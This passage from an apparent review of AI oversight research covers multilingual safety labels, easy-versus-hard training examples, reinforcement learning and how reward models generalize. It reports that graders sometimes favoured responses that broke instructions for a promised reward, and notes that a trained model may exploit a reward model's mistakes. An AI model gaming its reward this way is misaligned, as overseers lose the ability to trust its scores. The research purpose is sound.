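Translating English labels is cheap, but the translated labels mostly cover situations English speakers thought of. One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found a model telling Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include those products. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) was an early attempt to address this problem, using human-written test prompts that distinguished global harms from local ones.

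Neuwinger and colleagues tested the difference directly by replacing generic details in translated requests with local groups, institutions or events, while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. The local versions produced unsafe answers about as often as the generic ones, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either version elicited were common to both. An overseer who used only one version could therefore miss many local problems, even though the overall unsafe rates were similar.

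Local examples can also make better training data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a content filter for Singapore whose developers found that simply translated training data reduced its performance. In another project, which covered nine languages, a filter trained on culturally adapted examples outperformed models trained on translated English data. Better transfer from English can't fully replace such examples, because an English dataset may not include the local product, slur or organization that makes a request harmful.

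### Reward models in other languages

A reward model must recognize good answers in every language it scores, and its weaknesses can spread to every model trained with it. *Relic* (2025) cites work from 2024 that found English-trained reward models often transferred to other languages, and one group called English a lingua franca for reward modelling. But in *Relic*'s own tests, reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages. It proposes putting a few relevant examples in the reward model's prompt, which requires far less labelled data than retraining.

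*CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed earlier ones on M-RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two answers in 23 languages other than English. However, the prompts and answers are translated, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model can predict what local speakers would prefer.

Translation can also help with scoring. One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that translating text into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Before paying for a full set of labels, an overseer could compare this approach with direct scoring on a few hundred answers that native speakers have graded.

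### English, more donors or direct labels

Labelling only English is a reasonable start when the model already knows the target languages fairly well. English was the best single donor in both the multiple-choice and the refusal experiments, and graders are usually easiest to find for it. But the overseer still needs a test set in every language that matters, with both harmless and harmful requests. The failures in Slovenian, Zulu and Amharic were specific to particular models, and English scores would not have revealed them.

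The case for adding a few more strong donor languages is weaker. Training on the six-language refusal set reduced the large model's unsafe rate in lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%, but that set had six times as much data as the English set, so more English examples might have worked just as well. On the small model, the six-language set did slightly worse than the English set. Adding donor languages makes the most sense when their labels cost only slightly more than English ones or when people will use the model in those languages anyway.

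Extra money for a weak recipient language is probably better spent on labels in that language. In the puzzle experiment, training in Swahili helped Swahili 1.9 times as much as the same amount of training in English. If gains grew in proportion to the data, an overseer who cared only about Swahili should pay up to 1.9 times as much for a Swahili example as for an English one, or only about 1.25 times as much for gains on unfamiliar puzzles. But gains tend to shrink as data accumulates, so Swahili examples could be worth more than this once English training has stopped helping.

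A small amount of training data in a language may not be enough, though. When Swahili made up one-eleventh of the training mixture, Swahili scores rose by 20.7 points, barely more than the 20.5 from training only in Telugu. An overseer with a small budget may therefore do better to concentrate direct labels on the one or two languages with the worst test results than to spread them over every language. Labels for local harms are a separate expense, and people who know the place have to write or check them even where training in English transfers well.

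## Choosing how hard the supervised examples should be

Overseers often label least accurately on the hard tasks where they most need a model to do well. On some specialised physics problems, people with a PhD or studying for one get as many as 40% of the answers wrong, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Labels for hard examples also take longer to produce and cost more. An overseer could avoid both problems if training on easy examples improved a model's answers to hard questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. Hard-to-easy generalization would also be useful, because an overseer who had already paid experts to label hard examples would not have to buy labels for easy ones.

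Published results disagree about how hard the supervised examples should be. Much of the disagreement is probably because studies differ in whether "hard" means hard for people or for models, and in whether the model learns by imitating answers or by reinforcement learning.

### Early results in favour of easy labels

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They used seven measures of hardness. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller models predict the right answer. They gave the model either easy or hard examples, tested it on hard questions, and calculated

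share recovered = (E − U) ÷ (H − U),

where E is accuracy after easy examples, H is accuracy after hard examples, and U is accuracy with no examples. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the possible gain.

The table gives results for eight or ten examples placed in the prompt.

| Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered (95% interval) |
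|---|---|---|
| Science, grades 3–5 | Science, grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| High school science and maths | College science and maths | 97% ± 59 |
| Trivia combining 1–2 facts | Trivia combining 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Maths problems with 2–3 steps | Maths problems with 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the school science result is precise. For the college and trivia questions, the recovery was not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The possible gain was also small in some cases. Across all the school science questions, ten examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, so nearly all of that gain is only about 6 points. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave a similar range for three of the four datasets, but not for maths.

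Hase and colleagues attribute these results to elicitation, which seems plausible given how few examples they used. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On the college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the possible gain, and third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

### What cheaper and cleaner labels are worth

Easy labels can be a better buy than hard ones even if each is less useful for training, because the same money buys more of them. Hase and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the model's internal states with 10 to 320 examples, assuming that hard labels cost twice as much. For the same spending, easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. The two-to-one cost ratio is a rough guess, which they support by noting that one dataset has about twice as many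 high school questions as college ones. Specialists can cost much more than twice as much as ordinary graders, which would strengthen the case for easy labels.

They also tested label noise, on the assumption that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Easy labels gave better results on college questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. A standard approximation helps to explain this. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, n labels are worth about

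n × (1 − 2e)²

correct ones. At these error rates, 160 easy labels are worth about 102 correct labels and 160 hard ones are worth about 58. If hard labels also cost twice as much, the same money buys only 80 of them, worth about 29. Easy labels would have to transfer quite badly to lose that comparison. The approximation does not cover mistakes that experts share, though.

### Training a generator or an evaluator

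An overseer can also use easy labels to train a model that judges answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared generators, which write solutions, with evaluators, which are reward models that score them. The study used competition maths problems with five official difficulty levels, treating levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. Its models were Llemma 7B and 34B, open models specialised in mathematics.

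Training generators only on easy problems lowered their overall accuracy fairly little, by 0.8 to 3.2 points compared with training on all difficulty levels. An appendix also reports results for training only on hard problems, using two sets of model-written solutions. The figures are the 7B model's accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | GPT-4 solutions: all tests | GPT-4 solutions: hard tests | ChatGPT solutions: all tests | ChatGPT solutions: hard tests |
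|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6 | 9.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| Easy only | 19.8 | 12.2 | 30.0 | 14.9 |
| Hard only | 18.4 | 13.0 | 30.4 | 15.3 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble generalizing both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy, but the differences are small. Easy training did almost as well as hard training on the hard problems, and the test has only about 260 of these, so one percentage point is fewer than three answers. With the GPT-4 solutions, the figures imply that the model solved about 28% of easy problems after easy training and 24% after hard training. Easy labels may therefore have transferred to hard problems slightly better than hard labels transferred to easy ones, but the test is too small to establish a 4-point gap.

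The case for evaluators is stronger. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easy problems, in most cases to score each step of a solution, and used them to choose among many solutions to the same problem. In weighted voting, each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer. One hard problem was to find the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds if it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. Of the generator's solutions, 139 gave the wrong answer of 36 metres and 99 gave the right answer of 10 metres, so a simple vote would have failed. The scores totalled 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting chose correctly. Across the maths test, weighted voting had a larger advantage over simple voting on hard problems than on easy ones.

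In a similar test with programming problems, evaluators still got weaker as the problems got harder. The generator and the evaluator both had 34 billion parameters and trained only on introductory problems.

| Level of problem | At least one of 16 solutions correct | Evaluator's choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| Interview | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| Competition | 8.0% | 3.0% |

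The evaluator turned about 68% of its chances into correct answers on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. Part of this decline probably arose because correct solutions to harder problems were rarer among the 16 and therefore harder to pick out.

An overseer can also train a model on hard questions that nobody has answered, by having an evaluator trained on easy labels score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Llemma 7B solved 14.1% of hard problems after reinforcement learning on easy questions with known answers, 14.9% after training on questions of every level with the evaluator, and 10.7% after training on every level with known answers. The gap between 14.1% and 14.9% is only two problems, and the evaluator also scored individual steps, so the hard questions may have contributed nothing.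 With another training method and the ChatGPT solutions, adding hard questions lowered overall accuracy from 34.0% to 29.2%.

Both of these 2024 papers used models far weaker than today's. Many of their hard questions would be easy for a current model, so the overall pattern of the results is more useful than the exact figures.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic about both directions. They rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Their method was item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In the version they used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

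P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units lower, the chance is 12%. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, this formula ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong, so an overseer who needs only a ranking can simply count failures.

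Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, then compared each model's scores on the other bins with its scores before fine-tuning. Training usually helped most on bins of similar difficulty. The gain shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and in some cases the score fell below the original model's.

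The pattern varied between datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, training on the easiest bin worked well for neighbouring bins but poorly for the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. On the school science questions, training on one bin made little difference to performance on the others. On school maths problems, gains transferred between bins moderately well in Qwen models but, in most cases, hardly at all in Llama models.

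These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Llama 2 70B was a base model, so a few examples could help simply by training it to apply what it had learned in pretraining. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which leaves less room for easy examples to help in this way. Hase and colleagues also asked whether easy examples help as much as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether either kind is better than no further training. Easy and hard examples can perform equally well because neither improves the model.

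The training method may also have caused some of the harm. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with one maths dataset made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written. Imitating unfamiliar answers may have harmed models on other datasets too. The smallest dataset had only about 76 examples in each bin, and every run used the same random seed. The broad decline in performance as the gap between training and test difficulty grows is probably real, because it appeared across several models and datasets. The drops below the original model's performance are weaker evidence that easy and hard skills conflict.

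Kordi and colleagues recommend training on a range of difficulties. This is a sensible inference from their results, but they did not test it by training a model on a mixture of bins.

### Hard for people and hard for models

The questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. For models, the hardest tenth of questions included a third-grade one about what happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and the easiest tenth included an eighth-grade one about the harmful effects of dams. Most of the human measures of difficulty that Kordi and colleagues checked had a correlation below 0.3 with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in school maths but −0.08 in competition maths.

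The last figure may understate the connection, because the competition set included only problems from the hardest official level. Hase and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as questions became harder by nearly all of their human measures. Human and model difficulty are therefore related, but too loosely for an overseer to substitute one for the other.

An overseer needs to know how hard the examples are for both humans and the model. Human difficulty affects what labels cost and how often they are wrong, while model difficulty affects how much the model can learn from them and how far that learning is likely to generalize.

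| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people to label** | Cheap, but adds little | Usually the best purchase |
| **Hard for people to label** | Expensive, and the labels may be worse than the model's answers | Needs experts, a program that checks answers, or an evaluator |

Because the two kinds of difficulty are only loosely connected, many questions are easy to label but still hard for the model. An overseer could look for them by running the model on a large set of easy-to-label examples and keeping those it gets wrong. This also collects mislabelled examples, since a good model will appear to fail whenever the label is wrong, so someone should check a sample. Kordi and colleagues found five wrong labels in the hardest tenth of the school maths problems, which was less than 4%.

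School grade and question length are poor substitutes for measuring how well people label. It is better to have ordinary graders label a few hundred examples that experts have checked and record the error rate at each difficulty level. Agreement between graders is not enough, because they may all make the same mistake.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

In supervised fine-tuning, a hard example always gives the model an answer to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the answer itself. A common method has it attempt each problem several times, then compares each attempt's reward with the average:

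advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is as follows.

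| Success rate per attempt | Chance that the problem teaches something |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 8% |

A problem can therefore be too hard as well as too easy, which may explain why some findings seem to conflict. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples consistently did better than using all the data, while easy examples gave minimal gains. That result makes sense if the model sometimes solved the hardest examples, but it would not hold for problems that the model never solves, which are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved fewer than half the problems in one widely used maths set, even with 32 attempts at each.

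Qu and colleagues tested whether training on easier problems could help this model solve 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained it either on those hard problems alone or on the hard problems together with easier ones, most of which it solved about 30% of the time. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The hard problems in the table are the same ones used in training. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions for school students.

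| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard with hints, about 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Adding easy problems reduced progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards rather than on the rest. Some of the loss could also have come from easy problems taking up attempts that would otherwise have gone to hard ones. But that alone should only slow progress, whereas success on the hard problems levelled off. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a closely related one.

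The easy problems still helped. Adding them raised the AIME score by up to 12.3 points over training on hard problems alone, and the competitions test general skill better than the training problems do. The experiment has no run on easy problems alone, so it does not measure how far the gains from training only on them would have transferred.

The hints were the opening lines of a human solution, usually just long enough for the model to finish the problem at least once. With them, the model improved on the hard problems despite the easy ones. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the full human solutions left it at 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. For problems the model never solves, an overseer may therefore get more from using an expert's first few steps as a hint than from training the model to copy a complete solution.

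### Easy training can narrow what a model solves

Average accuracy can hide a loss of rare successes. Researchers often measure these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. If training reduces that 1% to zero, average accuracy barely changes but pass@128 falls to zero.

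Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems sorted by how often the model solved them. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on their three tests by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems raised it by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two tests and lowered it by 0.9 on the third. These gains are tiny (0.2 points is one problem out of 500), so the better supported finding is that training on easy problems did harm and training on hard problems mostly avoided it.

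When training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems it had never solved before, but it gradually lost the ability to solve easier ones and its average accuracy fell. This would often be a bad tradeoff for an ordinary assistant, because most users see only one answer. It could be worthwhile for a model that searches for proofs, where a program can check thousands of attempts and only one has to work.

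### Agents learn their surroundings from easy tasks

Easy training transferred much better in a set of agent tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models by reinforcement learning in five environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. They classed tasks as easy or hard by how well a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did on them before training. The table gives that model's WebShop scores.

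| Training tasks | Score on easy tasks | Score on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 17.4 |
| Easy | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| Hard | 87.9 | 81.4 |

Hard training removed slightly more of the shortfall on easy tasks (78%) than easy training removed on hard tasks (73%). Easy training still produced the larger gain in points, raising the score on hard tasks by 60.1 while hard training raised the score on easy tasks by 43.8, because scores on the hard tasks had more room to rise.

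The comparison with direct training is more useful to an overseer. On WebShop, easy training gave 94% of the gain on hard tasks that hard training gave, so hard labels would be worth paying only slightly more for. Results were less consistent in other environments. Across two models and five environments, hard training did better than easy training on hard tasks in eight of ten cases, while easy training did better on easy tasks in six.

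The transfer is probably strong because easy and hard tasks in one environment share the same pages, commands and rules. An agent that doesn't know how to search the shop will fail at both, and it can learn to search from either. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 4.75 points, which fits this explanation. Maths problems don't share an unfamiliar interface, so an easy problem may teach less about a hard one.

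Xi and colleagues say that training on easy tasks first and hard ones second gives the best results in most cases, but in their own figures this order had the highest overall score in only five of the ten cases. It is therefore a reasonable option to try, but not a firm rule.

Difficulty labels can also be wrong or go out of date in reinforcement learning. A problem the model solves 5% of the time at the start may soon become easy. Another may look impossible only because the limit on answer length cuts off long solutions. Xi and colleagues used the larger model's results to sort tasks for a smaller model too, though different tasks may be hard for each model. An overseer should measure success rates on the model being trained, with a realistic length limit, and repeat the measurement during training.

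### Labelling hard examples imperfectly

Another option is to label the hard examples anyway and accept some mistakes. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one that stands in for a fallible person. They hope the strong model will learn the intended task and make fewer mistakes than the weaker model. Sun and colleagues point out that this approach relies on unreliable labels for hard tasks, whereas easy-to-hard generalization relies on good labels for easy ones.

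Comparing the strong model with its weak teacher can make the method look better than it is. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 70% after training on the teacher's labels. If the strong model would have scored 72% without this training, the labels lowered its score, even though it beat the teacher by 10 points. Hase and colleagues therefore use the strong model without this training as the baseline.

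Distribution shift is especially dangerous because a labeller can make different kinds of mistakes on different kinds of examples. A weak model that checks news summaries might make scattered mistakes that largely average out, but on court filings it might mark every unfamiliar citation as unsupported. A strong model trained on these labels could easily learn that rule and end up worse than the weak model, or worse than it was before training, and test labels from the same weak model would not reveal the problem. Imperfect labels are safer when experts have checked a sample from the hard distribution and found no consistent pattern in the mistakes.

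### Choosing easy, hard or mixed examples

Labels on easy examples are the best starting point when the model probably has the skill already, or when hard tasks mostly require knowing an environment that the model can also learn about from easy tasks. They are also a good choice when the goal is to train an evaluator, or when people mislabel a fifth or more of the hard examples. The case for them weakens as the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard tasks grows.

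Hard examples are worth paying for when the labels are reliable and the model already does well on easy examples. For reinforcement learning, the model should also solve the hard examples at least occasionally, alone or with a hint. Hard examples are much more attractive when a program can check the answers, because nobody has to label them.

A mixture of easy and hard examples is safer when users will bring tasks of every difficulty, since training only on hard examples can make a model worse at easy ones. In reinforcement learning, however, a large share of easy problems can stop progress on hard ones. An overseer should track easy and hard scores separately during training, because the average can rise even when the model is getting worse at easy tasks or has stopped improving on hard ones.

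If an overseer's hardest tasks have no reliable answers, the overseer can use easier levels in their place to see how quickly transfer declines. The overseer could, for example, train on level 1 and test on levels 2, 3 and 4. If the benefit has almost disappeared by level 4, relying on easy labels for level 5 would be risky. If the benefit holds steady, relying on them is more reasonable, though the pattern may still change once people can no longer check the answers.

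## Choosing the tasks to grade and training the grader

Overseers also have to choose between tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers, and open-ended tasks, such as chat, that only a person or a reward model can judge. Checkable tasks are easy to grade and the grades are usually right, but training on them may generalize less well. In an experiment that compared both directions, training on chat improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths produced a much smaller share of the possible gain in chat. An overseer who chooses open-ended tasks for this reason will depend on a reward model, which also has to generalize.

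### Maths problems and chat requests

Most comparisons of the two kinds of training change both the prompts and how the answers are scored. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each run used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only been pretrained, with 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so a verifier can't score them.

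The table gives scores in percent. The two chat tests measure how often a judge model picks the tested model's response over one from an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | Maths | Code | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
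| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training produced 93% of the maths gain from maths training with a verifier. Maths training produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. The asymmetry is probably real, because comparing each gain with the gain from direct training largely corrects for some tests having more room for improvement than others, but its size depends heavily on the test. The shares were similar for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 90% for maths and 43% for AlpacaEval.

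A verifier gives two correct answers the same reward even if one is clear and the other is messy, so it does not directly reward the qualities of a good chat response. More checkable data does not fix this. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Switching to a reward model helps more when the prompts allow varied answers. It added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with maths prompts and 12.7 with questions from many subjects.

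Chat training may help maths because the reward model's preferences partly track correctness, as Yin and colleagues suggest. It probably also draws out maths ability the model already had. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths or statistics, yet 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the maths score to 76.4%. The AlpacaEval score kept rising with more prompts, from 34.8% at 1,000 to 61.2% at 5,000.

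Some of the chat gain from maths training also looks like elicitation. The Qwen model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard responses before training and 3.2% after maths training. A model that has learned to finish its answers will look much better at chat. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, had less to gain from elicitation. Maths training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. The asymmetry may therefore be larger for the kind of model an overseer is likely to start from.

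It is doubtful that maths training keeps a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues think it does, and it scored 14.3% to chat training's 11.7%. But two runs of another mixture that differed only in their random seed scored 14.4% and 12.9%, and in the 8-billion-parameter model chat training was ahead, by 15.7% to 13.5%.

The chat results rely on AI judges, which may favour some of the same responses as the reward model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, chat training's lead over maths training fell from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.6 or 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Chat training still led, but its lead might be even smaller with human judges. None of the tests measured honesty or safety.

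The comparison also leaves out most of the labelling cost. The chat prompts needed no new labels because someone had already trained the reward model on a large set of human preferences. An overseer with a good reward model should probably include plenty of open-ended prompts. An overseer without one would first have to pay for those preferences, and might do better to start with checkable tasks.

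Mixing the two is a reasonable compromise. Training on half maths and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer, gave 78.6% in maths and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Scoring the maths half with a verifier raised maths to 81.0% but lowered AlpacaEval to 46.5%. Training on maths with a verifier and then on chat gave the best maths score, 83.2%, although this took twice as much training.

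### Maths training can help or harm other abilities

Whether maths training carries over to other tasks also depends on how the model learns. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems by two methods. One was imitation of a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning, and the other was reinforcement learning from the answers alone. The table gives average scores in percent.

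| Training on maths | Maths | Science, code, planning and medicine | Conversation, instructions and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved other kinds of reasoning, but imitation seriously damaged abilities outside reasoning. The score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after imitation, but was 70.0% after reinforcement learning. The largest gain from reinforcement learning in the last column was in answering questions within a conversation, from 10.0% to 28.2%. Such a low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the expected form. Reinforcement learning on maths therefore seems to have preserved these abilities rather than taught them.

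Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. In replies to a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had noticeably changed the model's ranking of 14 words or word fragments, while imitation had changed 158, many of them reasoning terms such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that don't belong in an email. The damage may also depend on how long the model is trained, since *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that scores on other subjects can dip and then recover.

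The training method can reverse the effect of chat training on maths. When Yin and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its maths score fell from 71.6% to 46.2%, whereas reinforcement learning on chat raised it to 79.2%. The two methods used different chat datasets, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

### What a grader learns from its labels

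A reward model trained on one subject might learn a general rule, such as "prefer the response that follows the instruction", and apply it to every other subject. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested this hope with 69 pairs of source and target. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to pick the response that better follows an instruction, and they measured

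elicitation = S ÷ T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) ÷ T.

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the accuracy after training on the target itself with the best available method, and represents what the model is capable of. Z is the model's accuracy without this training, when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. Dividing by T adjusts for differences in the accuracy the model can reach on each target. Clymer and colleagues included several pairs in both directions, such as code and US history, and cooking and maths.

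Training on Python problems gave 84% accuracy on US history questions, an elicitation of 87%, so T was about 97%. The elicitation figure slightly overstates how well the grader generalized, because random guessing between two responses is right half the time and would already give an elicitation of 52%. Measured from chance, training on Python gave (84 − 50) ÷ (97 − 50), or about 72%, of the possible gain, which is still impressive for an apparently unrelated subject.

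The results were very different on other tests. Clymer and colleagues wrote "probing shifts," in which a plausible but unintended rule would lead the grader to the wrong response.

| Grader trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Reachable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | US history | 84% | 97% |
| Code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Code | Instructions to give a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
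| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Problems that tempt people into a logical mistake | 13% | 100% |

In one test of the fourth kind, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capital letters, even though the responder would receive $100 for using them. Graders often favoured the response that used capitals to get the money. They did not fail every such test (the grader trained on pattern puzzles scored 94% on one test for flattery), but good transfer between subjects did not prevent these failures.

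The US history result was weak evidence about the rule because several rules lead to the same choices there:

| Rule the grader might use | History question | Instruction to give a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the response that follows the instruction | right | right |
| Pick the accurate response | right | wrong |
| Pick the response most typical of internet text | usually right | usually wrong |

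A high score on history is consistent with all three rules, so adding more history questions would make the score more precise without making the intended rule any more likely than the other two. Distinguishing between the rules requires cases where they disagree.

Clymer and colleagues found that the graders favoured responses that a pretrained model finds probable. The graders agreed with the pretrained model's choices on 70% of test examples, but with the correct answers on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues proposed that the graders had learned to recognize a persona common in internet text, such as a helpful, agreeable person. This explanation is plausible but not well established. If the graders had instead learned from the training data that probable text is good, they should have made more of these mistakes when trained on sources where that shortcut worked better, but the correlation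 was only 0.2. Larger models transferred better between subjects but, on average, no better on the probing shifts.

A few well-chosen labels can make a large difference. In one test for flattery, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target sharply raised accuracy. But a grader that had learned to prefer short responses still preferred them even when 10% of the examples favoured long ones. An overseer should therefore label some cases where the intended rule and the most likely shortcuts disagree, then test whether those labels had any effect.

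Current reward models still have some of this weakness. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they can match a response to what the user asked for, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model that Yin and colleagues used for their main chat results scored 68.0% on this test. A reward model can evidently improve a small model's chat and still often miss which kind of answer the user wants.

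### Testing by analogy

When nobody can judge a task, an overseer has to test the grader on similar tasks that people can judge. Clymer and colleagues proposed using analogous shifts between training and test tasks, where the correct answers are known. For example, to decide whether to trust a grader trained on easy summaries, an overseer could train it on summaries of news articles and test it on summaries of court filings that lawyers have checked. The test should include polished summaries with an unsupported claim and clumsy ones that are accurate, so that a grader that rewards good style would fail.

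Failure on such a test is more informative than success. If a grader trained on news fails on court filings, there is little reason to trust the training method for research that no one can check. But a grader that passes 20 tests out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Even that bound assumes the real task is a random draw from the same pool as the tests, which it isn't, because the overseer could only choose tests with known answers.

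Clymer and colleagues note that a grader could pass all of their tests by imitating human judgement, which would not help on tasks that people misjudge. High average accuracy is also not enough for a reward model, because the model being trained may find and exploit the cases that the reward model gets wrong.

Analogies are more useful for comparing training methods. On the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary fine-tuning raised differential elicitation by an average of 4%, while a method that reads a direction from the model's internal activity raised it by 12%, out of a possible 48%. Even the second method was near or below chance on 6 of the 15. Such comparisons can start on smaller models, since accuracy across the 69 shifts correlated at 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models, though the correlation was 0.74 between the 3- and 30-billion-parameter models.

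### Recent tests of reward models

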